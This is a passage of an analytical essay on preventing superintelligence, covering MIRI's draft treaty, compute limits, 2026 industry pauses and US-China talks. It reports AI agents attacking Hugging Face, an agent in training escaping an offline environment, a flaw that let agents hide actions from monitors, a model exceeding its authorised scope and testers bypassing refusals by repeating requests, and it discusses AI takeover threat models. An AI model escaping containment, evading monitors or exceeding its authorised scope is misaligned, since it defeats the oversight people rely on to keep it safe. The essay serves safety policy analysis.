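A limit on computing becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is roughly half the computing used in the largest recent training runs. After a few more years, people might be able to train a dangerous AI on ordinary computers, which governments couldn't monitor without extreme intrusion.

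This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, and how long the treaty lasts depends on how well the research restrictions work. Research is harder to restrict than data centres, which need a building and a power supply, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere. According to the draft, most researchers want a legal job and a salary, so making the work illegal would greatly slow it down. That seems right, though single ideas can matter a lot. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress by itself.

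Secret projects are also a worry. The draft assumes that sixteen H100s, used efficiently, would take about two years to reach the Strict Threshold. The table below shows how long hidden clusters of other sizes would take at the same speed per chip. The last column shows the time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated compute of the largest recent training runs.

| H100-equivalents | How hard the draft expects them to be to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
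|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | May be quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 160 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 2 months |

A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could break the limit in less than two weeks but would need 16 years to match a run that companies have already done, so inspectors only need to find the large collections of chips. This depends on the research ban, because every threefold improvement in algorithms cuts the times in the last column by two thirds.

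### Enforcement against countries that refuse

When Critch proposed his shutdown network, Yudkowsky asked what it would do to countries that refused to take part. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's own institute covers such countries. If members have credible evidence that anyone is trying to develop superintelligence, they would normally begin with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may use military force against the facilities involved. These measures apply even to countries that never signed. Abecassis, one of the draft's four writers, recommends thinking of the agreement as a defensive military coalition.

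Leaving the treaty wouldn't free a country from its restrictions either. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it began work on superintelligence. Members consent to this rule by joining, but they would also impose it on countries that hadn't joined.

Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so stopping it is self-defence. The argument is strong if they are right about the danger, but a government that thinks they are wrong will see an attempt by the two leading AI powers to keep everybody else behind. The draft tries to make joining attractive by allowing only members to own and make AI chips, under supervision. It also forbids using an attack as a pretext for taking territory. However,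 a single member can still act on its own evidence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions. MIRI thinks one superintelligence could kill everyone, so the agreement it proposes has to work every time, including against countries that already have nuclear weapons and could strike back.

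Governments could also misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is also an argument against a pivotal act by a laboratory.

### The time it takes to negotiate

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. There may be less time to negotiate a treaty on AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years. Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier, so they give the time until others build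 dangerous AI only if that frontier is already dangerous.

Much of the technical work could go faster. Intelligence services could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Engineers might need two to five years to develop chips that reliably report their own use, but on-site inspectors could check compliance until then. Most of the delay would therefore be political, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

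MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change it. The history of gain-of-function research is a reason not to rely on such a change. In the meantime, the draft offers a gradual path from joint declarations and information sharing to binding limits. Even the US-China talks of 2026 would belong to its early stages. Governments could start on this path before they agree on the danger, but it has no dates, so they could easily still be sharing information when the dangerous AI arrives.

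### Prevention without advanced AI

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had implemented it in late 2025. It relies on inspectors, cameras, sales records, satellites and export controls, none of which requires advanced AI. For a coalition led by the United States and China, the prevention threshold may therefore have been no higher than what states could already do. MIRI still believed that vastly superhuman AI was the main danger. But even if only a vastly superhuman AI could defeat humanity, stopping other people from building one may not require an AI that capable.

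Governments, unlike a laboratory that sets out to burn GPUs, can send inspectors to data centres in their own territory. They need superior force only against states that refuse to join, and a coalition with most of the world's military power would already have it against nearly all of them.

A treaty is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts, because that argument concerns acts a weak AI could perform, whereas a treaty depends on persuading people who oppose a shutdown. MIRI now spends most of its effort trying to persuade them.

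However, the treaty has to come early, because inspectors would be little use once somebody had built a superintelligence. Prevention gets harder even before then, as chips spread and algorithms improve, so a coalition that waits may eventually need advanced AI to do what inspectors could have done earlier.

The draft is also less suited to a world in which human-level AIs could defeat humanity by their numbers. It restricts the training of new AIs but lets people keep running existing ones, because in August 2025 it wasn't obvious that these could contribute much to building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, or cause a catastrophe when people run it, governments will also have to control its use, which is more invasive. If Anthropic's figures for how much of its AI research Claude now leads are accurate, this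 point is probably much closer than it was when they wrote the draft. A collective of human-level AIs could become dangerous without further training if it had enough chips to run on, so inspectors would have to know what millions of copies were doing as well as whether anyone was training a new model.

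## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI by agreement

MIRI's draft treaty needs political will, which MIRI admitted was missing in late 2025. Some appeared in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack in July, AI companies paused parts of their training, more than a thousand of their employees asked for a way to slow AI development, and the American and Chinese governments set up talks on superintelligence. Nobody planned these steps as a whole, but they are a test of the pivotal process Critch proposed in 2022 because they involve several institutions acting gradually and by consent.

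### The employees' letter

Critch had hoped AI companies would convince outsiders by showing them surprising abilities. OpenAI's agents showed such abilities by accident, and some of the first people to react were inside the companies. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported an early count of 1,134 signatures in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,300. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

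In the passage CNN quotes, the letter's signatories ask the US government to back work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to slow AI down if necessary, which is more cautious than the call to slow it down that CNN reported.

According to IFP, a think tank, the letter claims that AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that preparing an option to pace the research is a good way to deal with them. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Neither government could safely rely on a joint slowdown without a way to check that the other was complying.

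The letter did not commit its signatories to anything, and any of them could go back to training a more capable model immediately after signing. But it shows that people at rival companies could agree on a sensitive subject. Critch had predicted that a laboratory planning a unilateral act would frighten its rivals and find it hard to work with them, so this cooperation modestly supports his view.

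The agreement had limits. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Days earlier, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The programmer Willison noticed that Anthropic's name was missing from that letter. The two letters are in tension, because a company can't take back a model once others have downloaded it.

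### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI slowed its development before reaching an agreement with anyone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that right after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra*.

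Another reason, besides the attack, was OpenAI's early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework labels Critical.

Under the new safeguards, software monitors OpenAI's models as they work and alerts staff to suspicious activity. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the runs it covers, an overhead that a rival could avoid by skipping the monitoring.

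Anthropic had also had incidents, though less severe ones, and it made a similar move. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's August measures soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in training got out of an environment meant to have no internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a broader pause than in August.

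OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. The environment still had outside connections for a few services, such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. It now intends to train its frontier models without internet access until it thinks its safeguards are adequate.

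OpenAI announced all this on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. These findings are a good argument for letting outsiders in. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't done the separate work of verifying the fixes.

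OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped plans to release it in October because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back to meet its own safety standards. Staff evaluate each model at every stage, and an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review their decisions.

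Restricting the release of models protects customers, but it does much less to reduce the danger of a company losing control of an AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a ban on releasing their models wouldn't have stopped them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in September that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow. If he is right, the most capable models will increasingly be ones that only their developers use.

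### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an industry-wide slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents might behave. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

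He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so a company could put the extra time to use. He thinks another year or two for alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

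His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

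Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

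Anthropic has since carried out part of its promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reports that embedded evaluators have begun work there. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because Anthropic could presumably dismiss them, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. But an evaluator who left after a dispute would attract attention, and that would hurt a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors.

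The second step is harder because rivals can't simply agree to slow down together. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between competitors. He would like a law but expects it to take time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

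In November he outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent fully automated AI self-improvement, and provide for pacing frontier AI in general. These proposals go well beyond what any company has promised and would bind companies that hadn't volunteered.

Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. MIRI, which wants a halt, would consider his position far too weak.

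### Objections from both sides

Some critics think Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei can answer that he is asking for legislation. Until there is some, though, the leading companies decide what pace is too fast, and they lose money if they slow down.

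Anthropic's handling of an earlier promise gives Karpf some support. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when a voluntary promise needs to hold.

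In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to the strategy behind the promises. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. thezvi thinks even the practices at the top are still "woefully inadequate". In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, which makes its rivals hurry too. He thinks a company in second place could also set an example. Amodei agrees that it could, though less effectively. He admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks the benefits have been worth it.

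On 15 September, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). His example shows that a careful company can delay a dangerous model without an agreement, but the argument for coordination is about less careful companies.

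Not all of his staff share his confidence. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people might lose control to superintelligence and urging researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

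President Trump rejects a slowdown. On 26 September he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and in November he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Alberto quotes his reasoning as "whoever wins AI wins" in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei agrees that China mustn't get ahead, but disagrees with Trump about whether the United States can keep its lead while slowing down.

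### The White House Accord

Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it, and in early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

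The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). A company that ignored it would risk displeasing him, which may matter a good deal to firms that depend on federal contracts and export licences. But Trump opposes slowing AI development, so a company is more likely to displease him by slowing down than by moving too fast.

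Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord could make these checks normal across the American industry, including at companies that had promised nothing. Its reported terms don't require anyone to train fewer or less capable models.

### Talks between the United States and China

Four days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their officials had already discussed AI during trade talks (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

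It isn't clear that the promised meeting took place. In early November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "we have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still establishing the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

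The two leaders did discuss AI there. Xi said their countries should work together to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. The governments met their deadline if the presidents' hour-long meeting counts, but neither appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry did announce the first meeting of a new joint Board of Trade, which officials held by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

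US chip controls make an agreement harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Amodei wants such controls, and protection against the theft and copying of American models, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. MIRI's treaty writers estimated the American lead at about six months, which is shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. But the controls also give China reason to doubt that the aim is safety. According to Alberto, Beijing called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI.

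### Restraint by individuals and agreement by groups

The events of 2026 match the pivotal process Critch described in some respects. None of the commitments in the table carries a legal penalty for breaking it.

| Measure | Who agreed | What they have to do | Who checks | Carried out by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Over 1,300 employees, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing | Nobody | Published |
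| Training pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, each for itself | Stop some training for a time | Mainly the company | OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days |
| Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Meet its own standards before release | OpenAI's own review bodies | OpenAI dropped the October release |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outsiders employee-like access | The evaluators | Begun at Anthropic, unclear at OpenAI |
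| White House Accord | Trump and six companies | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Auditors and a presidential appointee | Appointee named, company compliance unclear |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Talk, and warn each other of incidents | Nobody | Leaders met in November, incident channel still in preparation that month |

Many actors took part willingly. The changes were also piecemeal, which made failures easier to correct, as Critch expected. A laboratory that had switched on a worldwide shutdown network wouldn't have had a second attempt, but when OpenAI's August safeguards failed in September, the failure did little damage, and the company could find the fault and try stricter ones.

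But the steps that slowed AI were not the ones that several parties agreed on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed some of their own work without waiting for a rival to do the same. The letter, the accord and the dialogue brought rivals together, but none of them has yet required anyone to slow down, which made them easy to agree to. A pivotal process would need companies and governments to agree to large sacrifices, and 2026 provides no example of that.

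The time gained was also small. OpenAI's two pauses of known length total 25 days, about 7% of a year, while Amodei wants years. The pauses covered only part of the company's work, and OpenAI used them largely to repair its security. Some of the safeguards will continue to slow its research, and OpenAI says they have caused great cost and delay, but it gives no figure.

None of these measures amounts to a pivotal outcome. A developer outside the group could ignore every item in the table. Embedded evaluators can inspect only the companies that admit them, the accord applies to only six firms, and a company that pauses doesn't stop its competitors. The incident channel might warn a government about a runaway AI abroad, if the other government noticed it and chose to call, but the warning wouldn't stop the AI.

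The American chip rules do restrain outsiders, but without their consent, so they are closer to the coercion Yudkowsky thought Critch's proposal would need. American laws can also bind companies that never volunteered. Several states have such laws for frontier AI, and Amodei's proposed legislation would do more, but none of these laws could bind a laboratory in a country that refused to cooperate. The dialogue would have to grow into something like MIRI's treaty to do that, which is still possible. Like the dialogue, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits at first, and governments added them two and a half years later. That is longer than the 6 to 12 months Amodei estimated for a dangerous botnet.

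### How far the warning moved institutions

Institutions responded quickly to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI changed its research practices at once. The employees' letter appeared 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the accord came 75 days after the disclosure. In early September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cited the summer's incidents as a "warning shot". By comparison, the first real stop in virology came three years after the ferret experiments.

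The attack was one of several causes. According to The Next Web, the letter built on Anthropic's call in June for a verifiable way to pause, and both Amodei and OpenAI gave AI's rapid progress as a second reason for acting. A trade truce also helped the talks between Washington and Beijing. Institutions probably respond faster to a warning when people inside them are already worried and have a proposal ready, as was the case with governments when scientists found the ozone hole.

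There is much less evidence that warnings lead institutions to do enough. OpenAI responded most strongly, but it owned the escaped agents and could stop them on its own. Institutions further from the accident did less. Other companies promised access for evaluators and auditors, the White House asked for voluntary controls, and the two governments agreed to talk. Soon after Amodei's first essay, Alberto concluded that the governments would prevent any slowdown. They have since agreed to more than he seemed to expect, but not to a slowdown.

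A worse accident might push them further. OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first, although the September escape did far less harm than the July attack, so repeated warnings may prompt stronger responses. But Critch's process next needs a law that binds unwilling companies, and Congress still hasn't passed such a law even for dangerous virus research.

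## How the need for a unilateral act depends on the capability required

The seven cases range from a laboratory whose AI would have to be more powerful than any government to a research ban that needs no AI. The defence network has two rows in the table because either one laboratory or many institutions could build it, and human-level help has two because it could mean emulations or automated researchers.

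| Case | AI capability needed | Who acts | Who consents | Time needed | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning all GPUs | Vastly superhuman | One laboratory | Nobody outside it | Unknown, but no more than the lag | Aligning the AI on the first try |
| Attack by a human-level population (a threat, not a rescue) | Human-level, in very large numbers | The AIs | A few human allies at most | Unknown | AIs with different owners may not cooperate |
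| Defence network, imposed | Enough to overcome armed forces | One laboratory | Nobody outside it | No more than the lag | False alarms and retaliation |
| Defence network, shared | Human-level collective, if rogue AIs are no stronger | States and companies | Countries that install it | Years | A country that refuses |
| Fast emulations | Close to vastly superhuman, to create them | One laboratory | The people it copies | No more than the lag | Neuroscience and hardware come too late |
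| Automated alignment research | Human-level or somewhat below | Many developers | Developers who adopt the results | Years, with no fixed end | AI may speed up dangerous research more |
| Gain-of-function rules | None | US government | Scientists who accept federal money | 15 years | Other funders can carry on |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | None, if it comes early | Coalition led by the US and China | Members, but not countries that refuse | Unknown, probably years | Political will |
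| 2026 slowdown | None | AI companies and two governments | Everyone taking part | Days to months so far | Outsiders don't have to comply |

In general, the plans with the least consent need the most capable AI, because a laboratory that acts without authorisation has to rely on power instead. The plans with the most consent need little or no AI, but they usually take years and can fail if one important party stays out.

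### The premises under both assumptions

The argument in Section 1 has five premises: someone will build an AI able to destroy the world, others will soon be able to build one too, some of them will be careless, no coalition will stop the careless ones in time, and whoever has the first such AI can stop them.

The first premise is easier to believe if a large population of human-level AIs is enough to defeat humanity, because developers only have to reach a level they already say they are aiming for. If only vastly superhuman AI can do it, the premise requires a machine unlike anything that exists, and someone who expects progress to stall can reject it.

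The second premise, that others will follow soon, fits both pictures, but the advantage a leader gets from a short lag differs between them. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If its AI goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in that time, nobody can match it until a rival makes the same advance half a year later. If its AI stays near the human level, the leader has somewhat better AI workers than its rivals and perhaps more of them. Yudkowsky's argument requires a leader who is far ahead in power but only slightly ahead in time, which is possible only if progress is very fast.

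The third premise is more likely to hold as more actors reach the threshold. If each of five followers independently has a one-in-five chance of being careless, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. Releasing a model's weights makes carelessness nearly certain, because anybody can then remove the safeguards. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one leading open model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, no longer believe anyone can keep powerful AI hacking tools out of the wrong hands.

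The fourth premise, pessimism about coalitions, depends on the capability required in two opposite ways. A lower dominance threshold brings the danger closer, which leaves less time for anything that takes years. But it also gives states useful AI labour when they need it. A government could use a human-level collective to check software for flaws, read chip sales records or analyse what inspectors find. This help would not be available if AI jumped straight from weak to vastly superhuman.

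Attackers get the same labour, though, and often need less permission to use it. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users, so the model could use each fix to find the flaw in the old version.

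Defenders have had successes too. During the July attack, Hugging Face used an earlier model in the same series to help protect itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic who calls this claim overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The hospital's problem is mostly that it is slow to change its systems, and a more intelligent defender wouldn't fully solve that.

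The two pictures differ most clearly on the fifth premise. With vastly superhuman AI, one laboratory might be able to stop everyone else, but the act would be extremely unsafe because the laboratory could neither rehearse it nor properly check the AI's plan. With a collective of human-level AIs, the act would probably be safer because people could follow much of the work and correct mistakes. But a single developer would own too few of the world's AI workers to impose its will on everyone else.

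The premise is therefore doubtful in both cases, for different reasons. It might hold at an intermediate level of capability, where an AI is slightly too strong for states to resist but still weak enough for its makers to supervise. Nobody has shown that such a level exists, and Yudkowsky denies that there are weak pivotal acts, which suggests he would expect it not to.

### The time available

Whether a coalition can act "in time" depends on three durations. Let *H* be the time from the start of a process to the first AI able to dominate humanity, *L* the lag before such an AI is in careless hands, and *D* the time the process takes. The process is in time only if:

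*D* ≤ *H* + *L*

This assumes that the first holder is careful, and *L* is zero if they aren't. A process that finishes in time can also still produce rules that don't work.

A unilateral act has a stricter deadline. It starts when the AI appears, so if the laboratory needs a further time *A* to align the AI and *E* to carry out the act, the condition is:

*A* + *E* ≤ *L*

The laboratory can shorten *A* by doing some alignment research beforehand, but it can't check that its methods work on an AI of that strength until it has one. A process can use all the years before the AI exists, whereas the act can only use the lag.

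| Lag *L* | Duration *D* | Shortest *H* that leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | None, since it could start when the AI appears |
| 6 months | 10 years | 9.5 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | 8 years |

Lengthening the lag from six months to two years makes little difference to the ten-year process, which someone would still have to start at least eight years before the dangerous AI appears, instead of nine and a half. The same change is decisive for the two-year process, because governments could then wait to start until they saw the dangerous AI.

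Amodei wrote in 2026 that his country of geniuses could be one or two years away. If such a population can dominate humanity and the lag is six months, a process that starts now has between 18 and 30 months. The chip export controls of 2022 and 2023, which took 11 months, would fit easily. A two-year process would fit only if *H* is at least 18 months, and a process as slow as the American virology rules would not finish in time.

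A lower dominance threshold can make a process that would have worked finish too late. Suppose the first human-level collective arrives in three years and the first vastly superhuman AI in eight, with a lag of two years. If only the superhuman AI can dominate, a ten-year process finishes just in time. If the collective can also dominate, *H* is three years and the same process finishes five years late. Someone who thinks the threshold is low should therefore start a process sooner, despite having less reason to believe in a unilateral act.

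The difference is smaller if AI passes through the human range quickly. For example, if vastly superhuman AI comes six months after the first human-level collective, *H* differs by only six months between the two assumptions.

The lower threshold may also shorten *L*. Fewer scientific discoveries stand between a follower and a human-level AI, and a follower can copy methods that other companies have already sold or published. A simple way to think about the lag is:

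lag = gap in capability / speed of progress

If followers stay equally far behind in capability while AI makes everyone's research twice as fast, their lag in time halves. If only the leader has access to the faster research, the gap may widen instead.

However, running a large population of human-level AIs takes much more hardware than one stolen server. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumes, a million copies would occupy about 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. These chips would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price, and according to MIRI's treaty proposal, inspectors would easily find a cluster of that size. A careless group with a good model and little money might therefore take much longer to become dangerous, unless it rents or hijacks the chips.

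### How closely followers trail

No one can measure *L* directly, because no AI has reached the dominance threshold. The nearest available figures compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. They are relevant because anyone, including careless people, can use an open-weight model as soon as its developer releases it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best models of any kind by four months on average since January, using an index that combined many tests. For each day, its researchers found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. They allowed generously for measurement error, counting an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When they required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag grew to six months.

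Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter test, it was at least five months behind when it came out, but that lag is uncertain because the margins of error for all three scores overlap.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, which matters more for takeover than most skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and matched one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities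 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate from Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures, including one for a test of reasoning from photographs about how to assemble furniture.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many tests | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter test |
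| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these are closer to Yudkowsky's six months than to his two or three years. But they are imperfect measures of *L*, and some are too high while others are too low.

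Some factors make the true lag of open models longer. Their developers seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the gap between releases can be shorter than the gap between the models developers actually have. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model at the time.

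The lag may be shorter if the first careless holder is a closed company, because some of those are much closer behind the leader. On Epoch's index, Meta's April 2026 model roughly matched models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier. Meta's laboratory was Yudkowsky's old example of a careless actor, though whether the description still fits is debatable. A thief who copied the leader's model could also reduce the lag to almost nothing.

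Followers' models can also be cheaper to run. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, AISI paid about $6 per task for the open model and $15 for the closed one. If dominance depends on the number of copies running, a follower with the same budget could run about two and a half times as many for work of that kind, which would offset part of the leader's advantage.

The largest problem is that these tests measure today's abilities. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the big jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The result also doesn't cover other skills. The lag at the dominance threshold could differ a lot from the lag on a hacking test, especially if the leader's AI is by then doing most of its own research.

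### Sudden danger and sudden rescue

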